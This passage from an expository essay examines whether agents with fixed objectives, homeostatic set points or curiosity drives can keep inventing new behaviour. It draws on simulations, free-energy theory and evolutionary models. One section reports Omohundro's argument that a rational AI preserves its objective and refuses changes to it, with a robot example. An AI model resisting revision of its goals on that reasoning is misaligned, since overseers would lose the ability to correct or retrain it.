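where p is the probability of each possibility. An agent that always does the same thing has an action entropy of 0, and one that chooses evenly among four actions has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. The second entropy in the formula measures how unpredictably the world responds, and α sets how much this matters to the agent. The agent looks for the policy that makes V as large as possible.

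One might expect such an agent to behave at random. Suppose, however, that the robot in the room has enough charge for one more move. It can drive to the charger or make any of three other moves, each of which leaves it stranded with a flat battery. To keep the calculation short, suppose that a charged robot will always have four equally good moves, and that every move has a predictable result, so the second entropy is zero. The value of being charged is then

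ln 4 + 0.9 × ln 4 + 0.9² × ln 4 + … = 1.386 / (1 − 0.9) = 13.86

A stranded robot can only stay where it is, so being stranded has a value of 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the best policy, which in this simple case gives each move a probability proportional to e^(γ × value of the state it leads to). This is e^(0.9 × 13.86), or about 262,144, for the charger and e⁰ = 1 for each of the other moves, so the robot drives to the charger more than 99.99% of the time.

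The robot gives up variety now to have more later. If it chose evenly among the four moves, it would gain 1.39 immediately but have only a one-in-four chance of a future worth 12.48 after discounting, for a total of about 4.5. Going straight to the charger is worth about 12.5. A robot that gave less weight to the future (γ = 0.5) would go there only 57% of the time. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) likewise attributes these agents' apparent goals to a tradeoff between long-term variety and being as random as possible at every step. Once the robot has recharged, it goes back to moving at random. The goal of reaching the charger has appeared and disappeared, although the formula contains nothing about batteries.

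Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated house of four rooms with a little food in each. Their agent built up its energy and eventually visited all four rooms, but it took an almost direct route to food when its energy was low. An agent that maximised food stayed near one source most of the time, and one that moved at random starved early. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extended the principle to agents that cannot observe everything about their surroundings. These agents also switched between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs.

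The term that rewards unpredictable responses can attract the agent to places where it can't control its movement. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the rooms noisy, so that the agent moved randomly there whatever action it chose. A larger weight on the term drew the agent into this room. More far-sighted agents spent less time there, because they could not reliably reach food from it.

### The ant that did more than run

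Moreno-Bote and colleagues illustrate the principle with a simulated four-legged "ant". The ant that maximised the variety of its future found several ways of moving, including walking, turning, spinning and jumping. Another, rewarded in proportion to its speed to the right, converged on running to the right.

That comparison is lopsided because the experimenters rewarded running right. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made a fairer one, in which the second ant received one point for every step it stayed alive. They added enough random actions for both ants to survive about equally long. The ant that sought variety still travelled farther and moved at a wider range of speeds, while the other spent long periods going nowhere. When they added food and a risk of starvation, the variety-seeking ant went straight to the food and only then began to wander.

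The ant can learn new movements without gaining new functions. Under the selected-effect account, a jump's function is the effect that caused it to be retained during learning. If the ant jumps because jumping makes its actions more varied, a spin that adds as much variety would do equally well. The ant then has many movements with one function, much as the 120 languages in the naming game all express the same five concepts. Under the more permissive causal-role account, every movement could have its own function.

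In experiments by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, a cat chased a simulated mouse around a grid that contained an obstacle and one source of food. The mouse often teased the cat, then led it around the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. This luring is a better candidate for a new function, because it has an effect that matters to the mouse and nobody put it in the objective. The mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse that earned reward for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of cases. Going the other way adds variety but not a new function, because both routes get the cat away from the food.

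The principle also gives no extra reward for actions the agent has not taken before. In its simplest form, with α = 0, the reward for an action is −ln p, where p is the agent's current probability of taking it. A jump with a probability of 0.01 has a reward of 4.6, whether it is the agent's first jump or its millionth. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that their agents find some situations interesting "regardless of experience", unlike agents that seek novelty or try to reduce their prediction errors.

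They also prove that in a finite world with fixed rules, each state has a single highest attainable value. Once the agent has found a policy that achieves these values, it has no reason to change that policy. The agent keeps moving, and its movements may never repeat exactly, but its policy is a fixed point. Under Guttenberg and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether policies are stable, this agent is homeostatic.

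Moreno-Bote and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case, which they call the grand roulette. A gambler who follows the principle finds a roulette wheel with a vast number of possible bets and plays it forever. If the wheel offers 1,000 bets, choosing evenly among them gives an entropy of 6.9 per spin. Choosing evenly among ten tools in a workshop gives only 2.3, unless the things built there lead to far more choices later. The gambler's bets keep varying, but none after the first serves a new function.

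### When a fixed objective explains too much

Someone who wants to defend fixed objectives has an easier method than looking for a good one. They can take any sequence of changing goals and describe it as a single objective for the system's whole history. Suppose that the robot pursues its own learning progress until noon on day 100, when a fault in its memory rewrites its reward formula, and from then on it pursues the progress of a second robot. Define

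U = (its own progress before noon on day 100) + (the second robot's progress after that)

The robot pursued U the whole time. The same method works for any system. Let f be the rule that determines the system's next action from its history so far. If the system is random, the history includes the random draws. Now let U be 1 for every history in which the system always follows f, and 0 for every other. The system maximises U, and U never changes. Even McCulloch's circular preferences fit, because U can be 1 for a history in which the system chooses A over B on one occasion and C over A on another.

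If such a U counts as an objective, no system ever changes its objective. The claim that endless novelty requires a changing objective would then imply that endless novelty is impossible, but only because of how "objective" is defined. If instead every change in what a system finds useful counts as a new objective, any system that gains a new function has changed its objective by definition. The claim would then be true, but no experiment could test it.

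A usable definition has to exclude both. One possibility is to count something as an objective only if it meets two conditions:

- It is a scoring procedure that actually operates in the system or in whatever selects it. If somebody altered the procedure, the system would come to behave differently.
- Somebody could write it down at the start without knowing what the system was going to do.

U fails both conditions in the robot's case. Nothing in the robot calculates it, and nobody could have written it down before the fault. If a programmer had scheduled the switch for day 100, U would be a real objective and the robot would have kept it throughout. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly object to calling something an agent merely because an observer can identify a state it seems to prefer, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all maintain a stable pattern.

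We can then test for change fairly simply. We store a copy of the scoring procedure at the start, and later use both the copy and the current procedure to rank the same pair of records, such as complete logs of two afternoons in the room. If the rankings differ, the objective has changed.

The learning-progress-seeking robot's objective counts as unchanged, because the old and new formulas give the same answer for the same list of errors. The variety-seeking ant's objective is also unchanged, provided that the logs include the probabilities with which it acted, which the formula takes as inputs. A body that has become tolerant to a drug regulates itself around a different set point, so this standard has changed, even if a higher one has not.

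In a generative adversarial network, the generator's objective changes during training, although the formula used to train the two networks together stays the same. The generator is trained against the current discriminator, which may well rank two images differently from a stored earlier copy. A claim about whether the system's goal changes therefore has to specify whether "the system" means the generator or the pair.

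Plants competing for light have no scorer to copy, and whether their objective counts as changing still depends on whether the logs record only a plant's own height or its neighbours' heights too. In such cases it is clearer to say that the selection pressures have changed, without using the word "objective".

### Why an agent would revise its objective

Under this narrower definition, a system can change its objective, but it may have no reason to. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a rational agent will usually try to preserve its objective, because it evaluates any proposed change by its current objective.

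Suppose the robot expects to make 100 units of learning progress in the next month if it keeps its current reward formula. If it adopts the objective of helping the second robot, it will spend most of the month helping and make only 40 units of progress itself. Its future self would have different interests and might score that month at 500 by the new formula. But the robot decides by its current formula, which counts only its own learning progress, so it compares 40 with 100 and declines.

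The argument has exceptions, some of which Omohundro discussed himself. Suppose the second robot owns a box of new toys and lends them only to robots it can see are built to help it. If borrowing the toys would raise the first robot's progress to 150, its present objective favours the change. But its objective would really change, so if the second robot later lost its toys, the first would go on helping, because nothing in it would favour going back. A prudent robot would take that risk into account before agreeing.

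Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine builds the same principle into a program's design. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including its utility function (its objective), once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) quotes the condition for replacing the utility function: the new values must be "provably better according to the old ones". A chain of such changes can still lead far from the original objective. But the proof for the first change must cover its consequences, including any later changes the new objective would allow, so the original objective indirectly influences the whole chain.

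Hegelich and colleagues conclude that a Gödel machine can never get beyond what follows from its initial axioms and is therefore inadequate for open-ended intelligence. The premise may be right, but axioms can have infinitely many consequences, so a machine confined to them need not run out of new ones. Hegelich and colleagues also argue that purposes derived only from earlier purposes reach a limit, much as a single fixed purpose does. If so, an agent that revises its objective only when the change serves the current one might gain little from this ability.

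Omohundro's argument applies to agents that can predict the effects of changing their objective and act on the prediction. A simple reinforcement learner cannot do this, so if someone edits its reward formula, it starts learning from the new rewards. An animal whose drives compete has no single objective by which to reject a change in one of them. Its thirst may grow stronger with age, shifting the balance among its drives without any part of the animal comparing the old balance with the new.

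Evolution can change goals even more freely, because nobody needs to approve a mutation. A bird may hatch with an interest in shiny objects that its parents lacked. Judged by its parents' drives, the time it spends collecting bottle tops is wasted. If the collection attracts mates, the bird's descendants will inherit the interest, and within a few hundred generations they may use the bottle tops to build things.

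## What homeostatic systems can invent

Mutation can give a bird an interest that none of its ancestors had. A purely homeostatic system has no such source of new aims. Its set points are fixed, so it can only invent new ways to meet them.

### The dark room problem

Some theorists think that all behaviour is homeostatic in a broad sense. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things last by avoiding surprise, a quantity from information theory:

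surprise = −ln p

Here p is the probability of what the organism senses, according to its model of the world. An event with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, and the organism can estimate this limit and so can act to reduce it.

The obvious objection is that an organism could avoid nearly all surprise by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss it in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, poses a dilemma. If an agent measures surprise only by how often it has received each raw signal, it should go to the least stimulating place it can find. If it may interpret its senses in any way at all, the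 principle of minimising surprise fits whatever it does. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper view, another does nothing, a third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees.

Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on the signals. The signals in a dark room vary little, but an agent whose model predicts a rich, stimulating environment will find the room surprising and leave. Some animals live in caves because evolution has fitted their models to caves. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, apply this reply to bodily needs. Animals may be born averse to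 low blood sugar or dehydration, so starving in the dark would be very surprising to them, even if the darkness is predictable.

Suppose a person's model gives being well fed a probability of 0.9 and starving a probability of 0.001. Being well fed then has a surprise of 0.11 and starving has one of 6.9, so finding food keeps surprise low. But a model that learns from experience would soon predict the hunger too. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying with their eyes shut could predict getting hungrier and then dying. After a week of lying there, the probability of starving might be 0.99 and its surprise only 0.01.

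The reply therefore works only if the expectation of being fed persists despite contrary evidence. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark accept this in *Controlled Optimism* and call such expectations optimistic. A body may expect adequate glucose throughout a famine, and this keeps it looking for food. An expectation that the body acts to fulfil, and that stays the same whatever the evidence, is a set point.

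### Whether the reply leaves room for invention

The reply gets the agent out of the room, but what the agent does next depends on what else it expects. Schwartenbeck and colleagues score a policy by comparing the outcomes it is likely to produce with the outcomes the agent expects to reach. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

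divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of an outcome under the policy, q is the probability the agent expects, and a lower divergence is better. Suppose an agent expects to spend 50% of its time in a workshop, 30% in a kitchen and 20% in a garden. If it never leaves the workshop, the divergence is ln(1 / 0.5) = 0.69. If it divides its time 50/30/20, the divergence is zero, the lowest possible value.

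This agent does varied things, but its expectations already included that variety. Schwartenbeck and colleagues treat these expectations as fixed, so the agent will not come to prefer the attic. They show that it will try several outcomes when it values them about equally, much as people vary their chocolate bars more than their cars. Like maximum occupancy, this produces variety but not necessarily new functions.

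The agent may still invent something inside the workshop. An expectation such as "I will be fed" leaves the means open, so the agent could fulfil it with a fishing net as well as a spear. An expectation such as "I will go hiking and read poetry" already specifies the activity it is meant to explain. The agent therefore has more room to invent when its expectations are few and general.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone test the idea that expectations about bodily needs can explain what people do. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a thermostat, a balanced electrolyte drip, and equipment for every other bodily need, and they doubt that anybody would stay there. A defender could add expectations about seeing friends and going on hikes, but Sun and Firestone object that this brings back the desires the theory was supposed to replace. They compare this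 move to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. That kind of explanation can fit any behaviour. Expecting something also differs from aiming at it, since people who predict that they will drink too much may ask their friends to stop them.

The Homeostatic Room is more informative about invention than the dark room. A hungry agent in the dark room has a reason to find new ways of getting food. But if an agent has only bodily set points and the room maintains them all, it has no reason to find new ways of doing anything.

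Seth, Millidge and colleagues offer another defence in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that an agent that minimises surprise over a long period has to seek information now, even if this is surprising at first. Suppose a room holds food for ten days. An agent that stays has no surprise for those ten days, then 5 units a day. An agent that leaves has 2 units a day for three days, then finds a lasting supply and has none. The surprise from leaving adds up to 6 units, while the surprise from staying adds up to 5 over 11 days and 10 over 12. Leaving is therefore better only for an agent that looks at least 12 days ahead. Sun and Firestone complain that the theory does not specify how far ahead minds look. They also mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, which will do little to improve the patient's predictions in the long run.

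Such curiosity is also satisfied once the agent knows where the lasting supply is and has nothing else useful to learn, after which it has no reason to keep exploring. The curiosity also depends on how a designer sets up the agent. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent that prefers predictable transitions. Under the standard rule, it would choose the actions from which it expected to learn least and remain in the most predictable part of its world. The designers had to adjust a scaling parameter in the rule to make it explore.

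### Reward as relief

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin link set points to learning in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. As with thirst, a reward is a reduction in the animal's drive, but the drive is now its distance from several set points at once. With two variables, such as water and sugar, and the ordinary measure of distance, the drive is

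D = √(water deficit² + sugar deficit²)

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of sugar, so D = √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal that supplies the missing sugar reduces D to 3, which gives a reward of 2. A drink that supplies the missing water reduces D only to 4, which gives a reward of 1, but the same drink after the meal would give a reward of 3. This fits experiments in which a strong need made animals less interested in rewards that did not relieve it.

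Eating and drinking earn 5 in total, whichever comes first. But if the animal counts the second reward at 0.9 of its value, eating first earns 2 + 2.7 = 4.7 and drinking first earns 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. Eating first also leaves the animal closer to its set points in the meantime. Keramati and Gutkin prove that any policy that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted distance from the set points.

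Without discounting, the rewards over a lifetime add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. This animal's total reward can never exceed 5. If it made itself hungry to enjoy a meal, it would lose as much reward from the hunger as it gained from the meal. It therefore has no reason to look for new needs, although it may have to work hard and ingeniously to avoid losses as its body uses up food and water.

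Keramati and Gutkin also connect drive, D, with surprise. If the probability of finding the animal in a state is proportional to e^(−D), then the state's surprise equals D plus a constant. A state with D = 5 is about 0.7% (e⁻⁵) as probable as the set point. This gives Friston's reply a precise form for bodily needs.

An animal can learn new ways to defend an existing set point. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received ethanol every day after a distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but the drop, which was large on the first day, shrank over eight days until it disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves before the drug arrived. A simulated agent that could either warm itself or do nothing learned the same response with a fixed set point.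 Under the selected-effect account of function, the response has gained the function of countering the drug, because the animal keeps it for that effect.

The same theory shows how a need can limit exploration. Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its set point and let it move one unit at a time. At first it moved at random, but it learned to avoid each step that had taken it further from the set point. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units away. This caution would help a real animal survive but make some solutions hard to find by trial and error. An animal might never discover the lake on the far side of a desert, because every step towards it makes the animal thirstier. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the theory to cover eating over longer periods.

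### When the old means stop working

A system with a fixed set point can keep needing new behaviors indefinitely if its environment keeps changing in ways that stop the old ones from working. Suppose the robot's only goal in the room is to keep its battery full. Somebody puts its charger behind the blocks, and it learns to push them aside. Then somebody puts the charger on a shelf, and the robot learns to stack the blocks into a ramp. The blocks, once an obstacle, are now useful to the robot, though its goal hasn't changed.

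This requires a system that can find other means. A thermostat whose heater has run out of fuel just leaves the switch on. Ashby's homeostat could find new settings, but only among those he had built into it.

The kind of change matters too. If winter and summer alternate, an animal needs two sets of habits and the ability to remember both. If its food sources run out one after another, it needs a new habit each time, but it starves once it has used up the last source it can exploit. Change can last longer when each solution creates the next problem. A village that burns wood to keep warm may clear the nearby forest and turn to coal. It then needs chimneys for the smoke and, as the mines get deeper, pumps for the water. People may end up building a steam engine to drive the pumps, even if they want the same indoor temperature throughout.

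For a similar reason, Constant, Friston and Clark (2024), in *Cultivating creativity*, look to the environment to explain how people reach new ideas. An agent that minimises surprise can leave a dark room only if its model already favours leaving, and it seems unable to reach any idea that its model does not contain. They suggest that people overcome this limit by building environments that keep proving their predictions wrong.

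The researchers tested a simple version in a simulated grid of 100 × 100 squares, with 250 rewards scattered over it. An agent started in the centre and had to reach an edge while collecting rewards. It could see only the squares next to it and plan only one step ahead. The researchers ran 100 agents in each of four conditions. In the first, nothing changed. In the second, every ten steps they loosened the agent's beliefs about where its moves would take it. In the third, they moved the rewards at random on every step, and in the fourth they did both. They measured variety as the entropy of the agent's moves, as a percentage of the maximum.

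| What changed | Average rewards collected | Average steps to the edge | Variety of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.98 | 50.0 | 0.05% |
| The agent's beliefs | 2.88 | 75.8 | 50.2% |
| The places of the rewards | 2.43 | 62.7 | 33.8% |
| Both | 2.18 | 58.0 | 66.6% |

When nothing changed, 99% of the agents went straight to an edge. The changes made their paths more varied, but on average the agents collected fewer rewards and took longer. In the world with moving rewards, one exceptional agent collected three rewards in 50 steps while varying its moves considerably.

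Constant and colleagues count a path as creative if it is both varied and successful, and a few agents meet that standard. But the agents had the same nine options throughout, including staying put, and a winding path to the edge achieves no more than a straight one. Because the rewards moved at random, what the agents learned about one layout was useless for the next, which left them little to build on. The village's coal mines, by contrast, created a specific problem that a pump could solve for years. So the experiment supports the idea that a changing world produces varied behaviour, but not that it produces new functions.

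### An algorithm that gets bored

In Yu and colleagues' algorithm, the pressure to move on comes from inside the agent. The algorithm trains two predictors. The forward model uses the agent's situation and action to predict what will happen next. The meta-model makes the same prediction from the situation alone, so it learns what usually happens in that situation.

Suppose that the robot can push a ball left or right, and the ball always goes the way it is pushed. The forward model is certain of the result in both cases. The robot has mostly pushed left, so the meta-model gives "right" a probability of only 0.1. When the robot pushes right, the KL divergence between the two predictions is

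ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.30

The meta-model then learns from the push. If it now gives "right" a probability of 0.3, the divergence falls to ln(1 / 0.3) = 1.20. Yu and colleagues call this fall devaluation, and they identify it with boredom, because an outcome that the meta-model expects has less left to teach the agent. The reward is the progress made in devaluation:

r = divergence before learning − divergence after learning

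The robot's reward is 2.30 − 1.20 = 1.10. If it goes on to push each way equally often, the meta-model's probabilities will settle at 0.5. The divergence will stay at 0.69, because the meta-model still can't predict which push is coming, but progress and reward will be zero.

The agent also learns how much reward is likely to follow from each situation, so unlike the robot on the play mat, it can plan beyond its next action.

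An agent can get stuck repeating one action if it is rewarded for seeking the most informative outcomes, though this reward might seem simpler. Suppose the robot can also throw the ball at a pile of blocks, with eight equally likely results. The entropy of a throw is ln 8 = 2.08, while that of either push is zero, so a robot that maximised entropy would always throw the ball. The thousandth throw would bring the same reward as the first, because nothing in the robot would record that it had seen such results before. Yu and colleagues call this a dark-room agent. Unlike the agent in the original problem, it seeks uncertainty instead of avoiding it, but both end up doing one thing for ever.

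Adding the meta-model is not enough if the reward is the divergence itself. While the meta-model gives "right" a probability of 0.1, the reward is 2.30 for pushing right and ln(1 / 0.9) = 0.11 for pushing left. A robot that pushes each way half the time averages 1.20, less than the 2.30 from always pushing right, so each update to the policy favours a single action. The meta-model would eventually assign "right" a higher probability, making left more attractive. But Yu and colleagues argue that, in practice, alternating updates to the policy and the meta-model reinforce each other until the robot only ever pushes one way.

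Rewarding progress means rewarding the agent for changing what the meta-model predicts, which pushes it towards outcomes it has neglected. If the meta-model learned only from recent events, the robot could still cycle through the same activities, as it did with its three pastimes. Yu and colleagues' agents learned from a store of past experience, which should make such cycles less rewarding.

They tested the algorithm in a simulated square containing one point that attracted the agent and others that repelled it. At each step, the agent chose one of 121 accelerations. It acted for 30,000 steps, then trained its forward model for another 30,000 on the data it had collected. The researchers ran each kind of agent 128 times and tested its forward model on data spread evenly over the possible situations and actions. For comparison, they also trained a model directly on evenly spread data.

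| Source of the training data | Average error after training |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread data, without an agent | 0.84% |
| Agent rewarded for devaluation progress | 1.24% |
| Agent rewarded for the forward model's progress | 1.29% |
| Agent given rewards recorded from the first agent's runs | 1.30% |
| Agent given random rewards | 1.63% |
| Agent moving at random | 22.15% |

The agent that moved at random did so badly because it got stuck near the attracting point. Boredom itself made much less difference, reducing the error by about 4% compared with an agent rewarded for improving its forward model, though the difference was statistically clear. The agent with recorded rewards came close to the other two, which is a puzzle for the theory because those rewards had nothing to do with what it had just done. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the size and timing of the rewards.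 The test also measured knowledge of one fixed world, where there was a limited amount to learn.

### Combining need and curiosity

The two kinds of drive have different effects once an agent's needs are met. An animal with full stores of food and water gains nothing from a new kind of food until the old one runs out, so the pressure to invent has to come from its environment. A curious agent in the same position keeps exploring as long as it can still learn. Its reward from any one activity is also limited, because its errors cannot fall below zero. But it can get more reward by starting another activity, whereas the animal gains nothing by acquiring another need.

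Curiosity has the opposite weakness, since it gave the four-legged robot no lasting reason to walk. Suppose this robot also had a battery to keep charged, and somebody moved the charger across the room. A robot with only the battery drive might never have taken the first wobbling steps, because they did nothing for its battery. A robot with both drives could learn to walk because it was curious, then keep walking after it lost interest because walking got it to the charger.

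The battery would also give the robot a reason to prefer some discoveries to others. If the robot had learned to spin, walk and turn over, it would keep practising whichever helped it recharge. And if its solutions changed the room, as coal mining changed the village's problems, each could lead to a new shortage and give the robot something new to learn. Its set point and formula for curiosity would stay the same.

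## The argument that a fixed objective runs out

A robot with a battery to charge and a fixed formula for curiosity could keep inventing for a long time if its solutions kept changing the room. Guttenberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect such a system to stop eventually. The reasons appear at different points in a review of evolution and neural networks, but one can assemble them into a single argument:

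1. Optimisation under a fixed objective converges on an optimum.
2. Convergence destroys diversity, and with it the memory of earlier solutions.
3. As a system becomes more complex, the benefit of further complexity fades relative to its cost.
4. A fixed game limits how much complexity can be useful in it.
5. For the rules of the game to change fundamentally, the objective or the pressures must therefore be part of the system's dynamics.

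Guttenberg and colleagues hold some of these premises only tentatively, and they describe several of the exceptions themselves.

### Why averaging favours a single answer

In ecology, this loss of diversity is called competitive exclusion. Suppose two types of animal eat the same food and start in equal numbers. One type leaves 2 offspring per animal in each generation and the other leaves 1.9. After 100 generations there will be about 6 of the slower-breeding type for every 1,000 of the faster (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). In a small population the slower-breeding type will probably have died out, along with any habit that only it had.

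A neural network can lose diversity in its outputs for a related reason. Suppose the network receives an input x and answers ŷ, and the penalty is f(y, ŷ) when the true answer is y. If it always answers ŷ, its average penalty is

F(ŷ) = Σ p(y | x) × f(y, ŷ)

where p(y | x) is how often the true answer is y for that input. If the network varies its answers and gives each ŷ with probability q(ŷ), its average penalty is

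L = Σ q(ŷ) × F(ŷ)

This is a weighted average of the values of F, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The network therefore does best by always giving the answer with the lowest F. If two answers tie for lowest, mixing them gives the same result as always giving one of them.

Suppose a ball rolls onto a ridge and is equally likely to stop one metre to the left or one metre to the right. A network predicts where it will stop, and the penalty is the squared error. If the network always predicts "left", its error is zero half the time and two metres the other half, so its average penalty is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. Choosing left or right at random also gives an average penalty of 2. Always predicting the middle gives a penalty of only 1, so the best network under this measure always predicts a place where the ball never stops.

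The derivation assumes that the penalty compares one answer at a time with one true answer. Other fixed objectives reward variety. For example, the network could output a probability for each side and receive a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. Assigning 50% to each side gives an average penalty of 0.69, while assigning 90% to one side gives 1.20. The best network therefore assigns both sides equal probability, and samples drawn from its answer vary. Another method, which Guttenberg and colleagues tested on simple distributions, gives the network several tries and counts only the best one. With two tries, answering "left" and "right" brings no penalty, whereas answering "the middle" twice still brings a penalty of 1.

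Ecology has a similar exception. Two species that depend on different scarce resources can coexist because neither takes what the other needs most.

So convergence doesn't have to destroy diversity, but Guttenberg and colleagues point out that the training of these networks still converges. A network that has learned both stopping places will keep outputting the same two, which preserves old solutions without producing new ones.

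### Optima that evolution may never reach

Biologists often picture evolution as a climb on a fitness landscape. Each genotype is a place, single mutations connect neighbouring places, and height represents fitness. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) studied a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on that gene and K others. Kaznatcheev proved that even when K is only 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long.

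Suppose, for example, that the path doubles in length for every two genes. With 100 genes, it would have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, steps. A line of bacteria that took one step every 20 minutes would need about 43 billion years to finish, roughly three times the age of the universe.

According to *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), this can happen even on a landscape with a single peak, where evolution cannot get stuck on a lower one. Landscapes on which evolution cannot settle at a peak give rise to open-ended evolution, according to *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019). But these are worst-case results, and nobody knows how common such landscapes are in nature. The 2019 paper also identifies a class of landscapes on which evolution always reaches a peak in a small number of steps. In this class, if two genes are linked whenever one determines whether a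 change in the other helps or harms, the links form a tree, with no loops.

A very long climb doesn't necessarily produce new traits. If each of the 100 genes comes in two versions, a path of 10¹⁵ steps switches the average gene about 10¹³ times. Fitness rises at every step, but the organism may only be recombining a few old traits. There are also only 2¹⁰⁰ genotypes, so the climb must eventually end. These results show that evolution under a fixed objective may not stop within any realistic time, but they don't show that it keeps producing new functions.

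### When more complexity stops paying

Suppose an organism has c parts, and one more part would bring a benefit of 1/c and a burden of 0.01. Selection adds parts as long as the benefit is larger. At 10 parts, the benefit of another part is 0.1, ten times the burden. At 100 parts the two are equal, and growth stops. At 200 parts the benefit is only 0.005, so selection removes parts until 100 are left.

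Even a small penalty stops growth. A penalty of 0.0001 would stop it at 10,000 parts, and growth would continue forever only if the penalty were exactly zero. Guttenberg and colleagues compare this to resonance, in which even a tiny amount of friction limits how far something can swing.

Growth can also stop because the drawbacks of adding parts increase. If each new part brings a benefit of 0.5 and a drawback of 0.001 × c, where c is the number of parts, growth stops at 500 parts. Copying errors are one drawback that increases with size. If an organism miscopies one letter in 1,000, about 37% of its offspring inherit a 1,000-letter genome intact, but only 0.0045% inherit a 10,000-letter genome intact. For 37% to inherit the longer genome intact, the organism would have to make errors a tenth as often. This leads to a paradox that Guttenberg and colleagues attribute to the chemist Manfred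 Eigen. Without error repair, a genome can't maintain enough letters to hold the instructions for that repair.

Benefits measured relative to rivals can avoid the first problem. Suppose the benefit of another part is 1 / (1 + lead), where the lead is how many more parts an organism has than the average of its rivals, and the cost is again 0.01. If the rivals stay at 100 parts, the organism stops growing at 199, with a lead of 99. If they add parts as fast as it does, its lead stays at zero and the benefit stays at 1, which is above the cost, so they all keep growing.

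| Benefit of one more part | Cost of one more part | Where growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1/c | 0.01 | At 100 parts |
| 1/c | 0 | Nowhere, though the benefit keeps shrinking |
| 0.5 | 0.001 × c | At 500 parts |
| 1, because rivals keep pace | 0.01 | Nowhere |
| 1, because rivals keep pace | 0.001 × c | At 1,000 parts |

The last row shows that competition alone is not enough, because a growing burden can stop the whole race. Designers therefore also have to control that burden. In *Tierra*, short programs copied themselves faster than long ones, so the system needed an adjustment for running time to remove this bias. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (Guttenberg and Goldenfeld, 2007) attributes continuing growth in its simulation to genetic changes that work the same way at every level of complexity.

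No one in the race has to change objectives, because the rule 1 / (1 + lead) stays the same. A fixed benefit that doesn't depend on rivals could also sustain growth. If every new part brought a benefit of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.01, selection would always favour adding another. Guttenberg and colleagues say only that diminishing returns are likely when a fixed external task partly determines fitness. Whether they are right about a particular task depends on how much there is to gain from it.

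In neural networks, returns can diminish for a long time without reaching zero. In 2017 measurements that Guttenberg and colleagues cite, networks kept improving at a fixed task as they received more data, provided they were large enough to use it. In image and speech recognition, the error fell roughly in proportion to N^(−0.3), where N is the amount of data, so halving the error took about ten times as much data. In predicting the next word of a text, the error fell as N^(−0.066), so halving it would take about 36,000 times as much. These results suggest that the learning method has no built-in limit at these sizes. But the networks were learning patterns that already existed in the data, so the results are weak evidence about whether a network could generate new complexity by itself.

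### Games with and without a limit

Guttenberg and colleagues think that even the best possible population of Go players would probably reach a limit on useful complexity. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements of stones. This allows only a finite number of ways to choose the next move, and so only a finite number of tricks. Programs that play against copies of themselves have found strategies that no human taught them, but only strategies for Go.

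The limit may be too distant to matter. A computer checking a billion arrangements per second since the Big Bang would have checked only about 4 × 10²⁶. Most arrangements don't require a new trick, so the number of useful tricks must be far smaller than 10¹⁷², but nobody knows how many there are.

The limit also comes from the size of the game, so it would remain if the objective changed. Suppose the players voted every year on what counts as winning, such as holding the most territory, losing the most stones or making the most symmetrical pattern. They would discover tricks that don't help in ordinary Go, but they would still be placing two colours of stone on 361 points, and there are only finitely many ways to rank the final arrangements.

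Some fixed games have no such limit. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) describes one by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in which programs evolve to name ever larger whole numbers. A program that repeatedly adds soon loses to one that multiplies, then to one that takes powers, then to one that builds towers of powers. No single method is enough to keep winning. The busy beaver function, which gives the longest that any program of n bits can run before it stops, eventually grows faster than anything a computer can calculate from n. There is therefore always a better program to find, even though the objective never changes.

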